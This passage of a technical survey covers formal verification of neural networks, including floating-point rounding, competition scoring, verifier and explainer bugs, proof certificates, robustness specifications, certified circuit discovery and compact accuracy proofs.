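One remedy is to do the verifier's arithmetic exactly, with fractions instead of rounded numbers. Jia and Rinard point out that this would probably be slow, and that the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. They knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

A verifier can instead use less computation by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the limits also cover the error in the running network. This works only if the verifier has the details of how the network will run, including the order in which it adds numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that ONNX files don't contain enough of this detail. A few studies therefore verify the network as a program, usually written in C, which specifies each operation but turns the task into software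 verification.

A third option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't change its results. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed result is never off by more than 0.004. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then recovers the exact value on any machine. Binarised networks are an extreme version of this approach, which is one reason to accept their lower accuracy.

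*TorchLean* (2026) addresses floating-point arithmetic in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are a black box to its proof checker, so TorchLean defines its own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, which lets people prove statements about rounded results. A user may still run the network on the ordinary implementation for speed, and TorchLean states explicitly that the agreement between that implementation and the model is then an assumption.

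### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

The same problem can affect counterexamples as well as proofs. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples in the verification competition broke the property on one machine but not on another, which they had not seen in earlier years. They published one set of results that counted a counterexample only if it broke the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran it, and another that allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

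A tolerance can make a true property count as false. In the two-neuron network from earlier, y reaches 2 but never exceeds it. If a counterexample to "y is at most 2" only has to come within a millionth of exceeding 2, the input (1, 0) qualifies, and the organisers would mark a correct proof as wrong.

For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues chose a single reference program to check counterexamples and required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both score points. The organisers call this a compromise, since the reference program also rounds.

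The table shows how many wrong verdicts the organisers recorded for the tools that entered in both years. The counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, so not all are false proofs.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
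| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

In 2025, the tolerance raised SobolBox's error count by 382 and lowered its number of accepted proofs by the same amount. Each of the other increases also came with an equal drop in accepted proofs, so all the additional errors were claims of proof. The highest count in 2026 was 955, for Agate, a new tool that its developer describes as a work in progress.

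### Bugs in verifiers

The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set of vision-transformer problems, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from problems whose answers they knew. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a narrow margin while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region being verified. They then discarded any chosen input that strong attacks could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier has a bug if it reports as proved a property that has one of these counterexamples.

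Three verifiers reported false properties as proved. On one network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did so for all nine false properties when splitting on neurons. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for at least 90% of the false properties on each of two vision transformers, and for all of them on a network with tanh activations. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false properties as proved, but neither could handle the transformers.

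The pooling error came from a library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library computed bounds as if a pooling window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different amount. Because both tools used this code, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The developers fixed the library after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected that another fault came from the tool's interaction with an external solver, but they did not find the exact cause.

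SoundnessBench tests a verifier on a sample of problems, so it can reveal bugs but can't show that the verifier has none. Testing a network on a sample of inputs has the same limit.

### Bugs in explainers

Marques-Silva writes that the guarantees of formal explanations matter only if someone can check for bugs in the programs that compute the explanations. In November 2025, he, Huang, Izza and Ignatiev reported errors in PyXAI, a public tool that explains tree-based models.

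In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers admitted one bug. When the trees in a random forest split evenly between two classes, PyXAI broke the tie with the wrong rule, so some of the explanations it labeled sufficient were not. The developers said such cases seemed infrequent and released a correction.

PyXAI's developers attributed most of the other reported errors to a difference in definitions. In their example, a model approves a medicine for patients who are over 5 and no older than 30, and for unvaccinated patients of any age over 5. It therefore approves an unvaccinated patient of 25. Fixing the age at 25 guarantees approval, so {age} is the only abductive explanation under the definition used so far. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees and returns two, "over 5 and no older than 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated".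 The critics count the second as an error because vaccination is unnecessary once the age is fixed. The developers reply that more general explanations help people find errors in a model. A doctor who knows that children shouldn't take the medicine would see that both of PyXAI's explanations conflict with that rule, but would see nothing wrong with "the patient is 25".

Both explanations guarantee the prediction, so this part of the dispute is about which kind of explanation the tool should return. Some of the reported contrastive explanations were wrong, but the developers say that PyXAI doesn't return them when it uses the rules relating the thresholds, for example that anyone over 30 is also over 5. A user who leaves out those rules would see no obvious sign of an error.

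### Proof certificates

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that proving them correct is usually infeasible. When a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it. When it reports that a property is proved, it can also produce a certificate, which is a record of the proof that a separate, much smaller program can check. Only that checker then has to be correct.

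*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates for Marabou. Each one contains the tree of cases from the search and, for every case at the end of a branch, a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction. A certificate that the two-neuron network never exceeds 2.5 could contain three cases:

- **Both neurons on.** Then y = 2x₁. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5.
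- **h₁ on, h₂ off.** Then y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- **h₁ off.** Then y = h₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives z₂ ≤ 2. One further rule, that the ReLU of a number no greater than 2 is also no greater than 2, gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that the calculations are correct. It doesn't need to search, and it avoids division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If a rounding error caused the verifier to get a case wrong, the check fails there and the user gets a warning.

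The checker can also have bugs. Marabou's original checker was an ordinary C++ program, so it could have the same kinds of rounding and coding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, along with proofs of the mathematics behind the checker. Greater reliability can make checking slower. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), let users choose between faster data structures and verified ones, and accept some parts of a certificate unchecked.

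Certificates can be extremely large because they need an entry for every case that ends a branch. The stability proof for a four-rotor aircraft involved 1.5 billion subproblems. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary parts of a proof, which reduced average proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%. But no method is likely to make every certificate short. If every true property had a certificate of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

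Recording a proof also takes memory and can force a verifier to switch off some of its optimisations. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces this overhead by first checking the property on a simplified network with any fast verifier. A slower tool produces the certificate only if that check succeeds. The certificate must also show that the simplified network covers all the behaviour of the original. Most results still come without certificates, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

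A certificate shows that a formula has no solution, but the formula may not describe the running program. If the checker takes its constraints from the verifier, for example, it could miss an error in the translation of a pooling layer. A certificate also cannot show that the property was worth proving.

### Small regions in place of meanings

No formula defines "this is a cat" or "this advice is harmful", so researchers usually prove local robustness around examples that people have labelled. Moving a cat slightly to the left in a photograph can change many pixels by more than the proof covers, and the proof then doesn't apply to the shifted picture.

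Each robustness proof applies only to one test image and images close to it, so it doesn't cover new photographs. If a network has a certified accuracy of 66% on test images, we can expect about 66% of new photographs to be provably robust too, but that estimate relies on sampling, just as it does for ordinary accuracy.

Language is harder because changing a word isn't a small numerical change. The competition's safeNLP benchmark shows what verifiers can do about this. Kaulen and colleagues describe its two sets of sentences. In the first, the classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to answer this honestly. The second concerns medical questions that a chatbot might answer with harmful advice.

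The designers built each specification in several steps:

1. They took a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?".
2. They generated variations meant to keep the meaning, by altering characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases.
3. They used an existing model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variation into a vector, and worked with vectors of 30 numbers.
4. They drew the smallest box that contained all of these vectors.

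The verifier must then prove that a small network with 128 hidden neurons assigns every point in the box to the positive class. The benchmark has 1,080 such properties, each with a 20-second time limit. A network that passes could screen the inputs to a larger chatbot.

A two-dimensional example shows what such a proof leaves out. Suppose three variations of a sentence have the vectors (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4). The smallest box containing them runs from 0.1 to 0.6 in one dimension and from 0.2 to 0.9 in the other. Its corner at (0.6, 0.9) is far from all three, and there may be no sentence at or near it. In 30 dimensions, a box has more than a billion corners. If the only counterexample is at a point with no sentence nearby, the verifier rejects a classifier that might never misclassify a real sentence.

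A fourth paraphrase might have the vector (0.7, 0.5), which lies outside the box, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Enlarging the box to include it might also bring in sentences with a different meaning, such as "Do you like robots?". The property would then require the classifier to misclassify those sentences.

The proof also starts from the vector, so it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which produces that vector. The claim that users' paraphrases will land in the box rests on the sample of variations that the designers happened to generate. The proof can still be useful, since it rules out every error inside the box, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise the question however someone asks it.

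### How far can specifications reach?

Some researchers want to specify effects on the world instead of regions of vectors. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple led the launch of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to develop the necessary tools.

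For a medical chatbot, a specification of this kind might be that the chance of its advice injuring a patient is below one in a million. That is much closer to what people want than a statement about boxes, but proving it would require a model of patients, their illnesses and how they act on advice.

Andrew Dickson's central criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate and its starting conditions are known. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a detailed model of the human body. He accepts that narrower guarantees are possible but doubts that they can cover the threats that worry people most.

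Supporters of the programme reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need a perfect model. Engineers certify aircraft using approximate models with safety margins. A world model can include its own uncertainty and allow for more outcomes than could really happen. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch control to a simpler backup system if they diverge. Work can begin in areas where good models already exist.

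Rounding shows how both sides can be right. Engineers design computer chips to follow precise rules, yet verifiers still used a slightly wrong model of them, and adversaries could exploit the difference. But published standards limit the error in each operation, so a verifier designed around how the network runs can allow for that error and still prove something about the real program. Nobody has a comparable limit on the error in a model of how patients respond to advice. AI tools may make verifiers easier to build, as they did for Vibecheck, but a faster verifier can't provide a limit on that error. For now, this favours Dickson on broad claims such as "the chatbot causes no harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues on systems whose surroundings engineers can already model with known error.

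## Can a circuit found inside a network be certified?

To prove that a chatbot never harms a patient, we would need a model of patients, but a claim about a network's own components can be proved or disproved from the network alone. Suppose a researcher says that 16 of a network's 31 neurons are enough for it to recognise a handwritten 3. A verifier can check this once the researcher specifies which images the claim covers, what values the other 15 neurons take, and how closely the circuit's output must match the full network's. The usual methods for finding circuits test such claims only on samples.

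### How researchers find circuits

A researcher first represents the network as a graph. Its nodes may be single neurons, convolutional filters or a transformer's attention heads, depending on the level of detail, and its edges show which nodes feed into which. A circuit is part of this graph.

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one for "indirect object identification" in GPT-2. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version has the same structure but three different names, so it has no correct continuation. Researchers patch everything outside the proposed circuit with values from corrupted prompts and measure how strongly the model still prefers "Mary" to "John" on the original prompt:

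faithfulness = (circuit's score for "Mary" − its score for "John") / (the same difference in the full model)

If the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the circuit scores it 3 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%. Other studies, such as *MechRL* (2026), compare the probabilities of all possible next words.

Early researchers chose components by hand. The algorithm ACDC automates the search by repeatedly removing the edges whose removal has the smallest measured effect on the output, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. The circuit it finds depends on the prompts, the replacement values and the order of removal.

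### Why the results vary

Miller and colleagues list six choices a researcher must make when testing a circuit, including the level of detail, the replacement values and whether to replace nodes or edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

The replacement value matters because it determines what the circuit has to do. If researchers set the other components to their average values over many similar prompts, those components still supply whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to choose the right name. If researchers set the other components to zero, the circuit may have to supply everything, and zero may be a value that a component never takes in normal use. Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores partly reflect the researcher's method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits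 Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports one experiment in which setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other prompts.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning the circuit preferred one continuation about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. Adding components brought faithfulness scores closer to 1, but not steadily, so a larger circuit could match the model less well than a smaller one.

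Even when the test is fixed, more than one explanation can pass it. In networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, Méloux and colleagues found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and single circuits that fitted more than one interpretation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a task in a large language model also has several faithful circuits with little overlap. A large network has so many subsets of edges that some very different ones must produce almost the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference doesn't change it.

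This doesn't make any of the circuits wrong. A refused loan applicant can have two sufficient explanations, and a network can likewise contain two sufficient circuits. But it does undermine talk of "the" circuit for a task. Two experiments on language models add to the doubt:

- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other.
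- Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks on five models. Disabling the attention heads and layers in one task's circuit hurt that task about as much as disabling those in another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent within them.

### Two properties a verifier can check

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the sampled test with a proof. They define two properties, both requiring the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's.

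A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the network's output for every input in a region, with the components outside the circuit fixed at chosen values. The two-neuron network from earlier computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). In this example, the circuit is the first neuron, the second is fixed at 0, and the tolerance is 0.2. At (0.5, 0.4), the network returns 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 and the circuit returns 0.9, so the circuit passes a test on that input. But if each input can change by up to 0.1, the second neuron can reach 0.3 at (0.6, 0.3), and omitting it causes an error of 0.3, which exceeds the tolerance. The circuit is input-robust around (0.5, 0.4) only if each input changes by at most 0.05.

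A circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the network's when the input is fixed and the components outside the circuit take any values they would take together on some input in a region. Inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.4) give the second neuron values from 0 to 0.3, so the circuit's output ranges from 0.9 to 1.2, at most 0.2 from the network's output of 1.0. The same circuit is patching-robust for a distance of 0.1 but not input-robust.

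Both properties compare two runs, as the equivalence of two networks does, so an ordinary verifier can check them. For input robustness, Hadad and colleagues build one large network that contains the original and a copy in which the components outside the circuit are constants. The verifier searches for an input that, when given to both halves, makes their outputs differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the copy runs on a fixed input while the original runs on a second input that can vary. Extra connections carry values from the original to the copy's components outside the circuit, and the verifier compares the copy's output with the known output for the fixed input. A version with three networks checks both properties at once.

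### Four meanings of "minimal"

The full network is always a faithful circuit for itself, so a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, which they illustrate with a network of six components and two inputs that can be 0 or 1. The components compute:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The network combines all six components with XOR, and since two equal values cancel, its output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for every input when the components outside it are set to 0.

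| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit | all six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is not subset-minimal because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful alone. The paper's example for the weakest standard is {v₁, …, v₅}, but that circuit is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. The full network better shows the difference between the two standards, because v₆ can be removed but v₁ cannot.

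### Removing one component at a time

The basic algorithm is the deletion algorithm for explanations, except that it removes components instead of features and requires a proof of faithfulness instead of sufficiency. One pass over 31 neurons takes 31 checks. Repeating the pass until no more neurons can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit but may take hundreds of checks. A binary search needs about five checks but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

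On the XOR example, an algorithm that tries removing components in order from v₆ to v₁ removes v₆ but none of the other five, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Yet v₁ alone would be enough.

This cannot happen if faithfulness is monotonic, as sufficiency is for explanations, so that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit. A single pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions:

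1. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust at the same time.
2. The region that supplies the patched values must include the region of allowed inputs.
3. If some components take their values from one input in the patching region and the rest from another, some single input in that region must produce the same combination.

The two-neuron network shows why the third condition matters. With x₁ fixed at 1 and x₂ ranging from −1 to 1, the neurons compute 1 + x₂ and 1 − x₂, so the output is always 2. A circuit with no neurons is faithful because it copies both values from another input in the region, and they still add up to 2. If the first neuron is added to the circuit, it gives 2 when x₂ is 1, and the second neuron's value may come from x₂ = −1, where it is also 2. The output is then 4. No single input makes both neurons equal 2, so the third condition fails. The algorithm would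 keep both neurons, since it can't remove either one alone.

Neurons that share inputs often have related values, so ordinary networks will often fail the third condition. The proof that a circuit is faithful still holds, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the circuit is subset-minimal.

### How small could a circuit be?

Trying every circuit would find the smallest faithful one, but 31 neurons already have more than two billion subsets. Hadad and colleagues instead look for blocking sets, which are groups of components that break faithfulness when removed together from the full network. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, just as every "why" explanation must overlap every "why not" explanation.

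Their program looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three. After each round, a MaxSAT-based solver finds the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection, so if the collection is itself faithful, it is a smallest circuit.

They tested this on 50 images of handwritten digits, requiring both kinds of robustness. A network with 31 neurons has 4,991 groups of up to three, and the program made thousands of calls to the verifier for each image. No circuit from the one-at-a-time algorithm was smaller than the lower limit, and some matched it. In those cases, the algorithm had found a circuit of the smallest possible size if faithfulness was monotonic.

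### Certified circuits compared with sampled ones

In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to look for circuits in four small vision networks. Three classify colour photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft on the ground using images of a runway. Each circuit had to account for the network's output on three images. For the classifiers, all three came from the same class.

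The sampling method allowed a removal if the output stayed within the tolerance on those three images. The certified method required a proof for every image close to any of them. The verifier then checked whether the sampled circuits were also faithful throughout the same regions:

| Network | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
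| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits were robust. The sampling method took less than a third of a second on average for every network.

The second experiment tested patching robustness. Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with those found by setting outside components to zero or to their average values:

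| Network | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Average: size | Average: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 min |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 min |

The certified circuits were again all robust, and the MNIST ones were smaller than those found by either sampling method. The percentages leave out sampled circuits that the verifier couldn't settle in time. For CIFAR-10, this excluded 31% of the sampled circuits.

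The tables show that passing a test on three images is weak evidence that a circuit will hold on nearby images. But the comparison favours the certified method, because the sampling method did not search for circuits that hold throughout a region. A fairer comparison would use a sampling method that also tests each removal on nearby images chosen by an attack, then runs the verifier once at the end. This might match much of the certified method's advantage with a fraction of the computation.

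The size of the gap also depends on the criterion. In the tables, the circuit's output score has to stay close to the original. When the circuit for a digit only had to keep at least half of the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust instead of 19%. The certified circuits then had 12.0 neurons, against 5.2 for the sampled ones, so the finding that certification hardly increases size doesn't hold for every criterion.

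A sampled circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at one image stays within it for sufficiently small changes, because the networks' outputs change continuously. Hadad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that even infinitesimal perturbations break sampled circuits. In their results, 74% of the sampled CIFAR-10 circuits were robust when the allowed change was about half that in the first table.

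Larger regions require larger circuits. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, no sampled circuit was robust, and the average certified circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The patching-robust circuits for CIFAR-10 averaged 65.6 of 72 filters. These circuits are correct, but they show little more than that the network needs nearly all of its parts.

A short list of components can also be hard to understand, and the certificate only limits the difference between two outputs. The paper offers a few informal interpretations. In one picture of a bird, a filter that appears only in the certified circuit responds strongly to the area below the bird, where an attack had concentrated its changes. This may explain why the proof needed that filter, but it is only one example.

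*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such methods currently work only on small models and certify a circuit's behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has since applied solver checks to circuits in transformers.

### Why the smallest circuits are hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in fully connected networks when the other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the output on one known input is NP-complete. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, limiting the network's depth doesn't make the problem tractable, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

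If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder than NP. The task is to determine whether there is a circuit whose outputs agree with the network's on every input. Even checking a proposed circuit requires a search over all inputs. A single call to a SAT solver can search for a circuit or for an input, but probably can't handle this combination of the two. Finding a smallest certified circuit combines the same two searches, except that the second covers a region of inputs instead of all of them.

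These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

They also prove that finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a known input takes only polynomial time. ACDC runs in polynomial time too, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit only has to contain one essential component, so it may contain many others that the behaviour doesn't require. A small change in the method may leave a different set of these, which could explain much of the instability described above.

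Stronger tests of minimality can also give wrong results. Niels and Iván showed in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that a circuit can pass the tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality used for the original GPT-2 circuit even though it contains a smaller circuit that also passes them.

A program can measure the redundancy in a small group of neurons by testing every subset. For a group of ten, it removes each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets in turn and checks which removals change the output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* applies this kind of test to small groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The test covers every subset of the group, but only for the questions the researchers chose.

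### Certifying that a circuit is stable

A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't show that the same search would find it again from slightly different examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that works with any circuit-finding algorithm. The method runs the algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and includes a component only if the algorithm selects it in nearly every run.

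Let p be the probability of deleting each example and τ the share of runs that must agree. The decision to include or exclude a component then stays the same after up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. It can cover up to 59 changes with many more examples. Because the method estimates the shares from random runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. Components without a clear enough majority stay out of the circuit and have no guarantee.

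This approach works on much larger models than exact verification does. On the GPT-2 name task, the stable circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was still correct on every test prompt. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stable circuits reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits.

In the image experiments, the full network was only 78% accurate. On a set of especially difficult photographs, its accuracy fell to 7%, while the stable circuits reached 94%. Anani and colleagues treat this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better, but they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that correctly classifies images the network gets wrong also describes the network poorly. The certificate covers only which components the method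 selects, so it doesn't address either concern.

### From a circuit to an explanation

A circuit shows where a computation happens. A mechanistic explanation must also describe what the components compute, for instance "this part finds the repeated name, and that part suppresses it". *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that such a description should satisfy. It treats the network and the description as series of steps and compares them at each step.

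One axiom, component equivalence, limits the error in each step of the description, but these errors can add up. If each of five steps is wrong on a different 2% of inputs, the full description could be wrong on 10%, so a separate axiom limits the combined error. Another axiom, prefix replaceability, requires that when the description replaces the network's first steps, the network's remaining steps still produce nearly the same output.

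The paper describes the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and reports that checking them takes little computation in practice. The axioms rule out descriptions that predict the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps, which a comparison of final outputs could miss. Hadad and colleagues' certificates compare only final outputs, but they cover every input in a region. A proof that a description satisfies the axioms throughout a region would cover both the intermediate steps and every input, and it would require writing the description itself as a formula.

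## Does understanding a network's mechanism make proofs shorter?

One way to test an account of how a network works is to use it in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns such an account into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. If the account is good, the program should need far less computation than running the network on every input, and the bound should be close to the true accuracy.

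Each proof has two parts. The first is a human-written argument that the program never returns a number above the network's true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The second is the record of running the program on one network. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

A program that always returns 0 gives a very short but vacuous proof, meaning one that provides no information about the network's accuracy. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but the length of this brute-force proof grows exponentially with the length of the input. A compact proof is much shorter than the brute-force proof and still gives a useful bound on accuracy.

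The program uses the account of the mechanism to decide where to simplify, but the proof is valid even if the account is wrong. Wherever the program skips the details of a component, it assumes the behaviour that would harm accuracy most. A wrong account therefore makes the proven minimum accuracy too low, never too high. Patching tests may use replacement values that are much more favourable to the explanation.

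### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The main example is a transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, and no ReLU neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. The networks' average accuracy on all sequences was 99.92%.

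The networks work in two steps. First, the attention head gives larger numbers more weight. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence (20, 48, 50, 7), the 50 therefore gets about 92% of the attention. Second, the head copies the numbers it attends to, so each number mainly raises its own score as the answer. The hardest sequences have several numbers just below the largest. In (49, 49, 50, 49), the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

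The order of the numbers hardly matters. Neither does the "direct path", through which the last number affects the output without passing through the attention head. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences contain only numbers that small.

### Three ways to prove its accuracy

**Brute force** uses none of this. The program runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million.

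**The cubic proof** uses the division into attention, copying and the direct path. Attention takes a weighted average of what the head copies from each number, and an average can't be worse than the worst of its parts. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the network is right about a mixed sequence if it is right about certain simpler ones. The simpler sequences for (20, 48, 50, 7) keep 50 as the largest number and 7 as the last, and use at most one other number, as in (20, 20, 50, 7) and (48, 48, 50, 7). The program therefore has to consider about 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. It assumes the worst order for each combination, which loosens the limit only slightly because order hardly matters.

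**The sub-cubic proofs** avoid checking every combination of three numbers by using the fact that attention rises with size. A number far below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value is unimportant, so the program can group all numbers below some cutoff and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. The cutoff is usually between 1 and 5 below the largest number. The program counts a sequence as wrong if it contains any number between the cutoff and the largest number, which applies to about 6.9% of sequences in the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. It also bounds the effect of the direct path separately from that of attention.

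The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of 2:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without averaging | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
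| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proofs are only 8 to 16 times shorter than the cubic one and lose much more.

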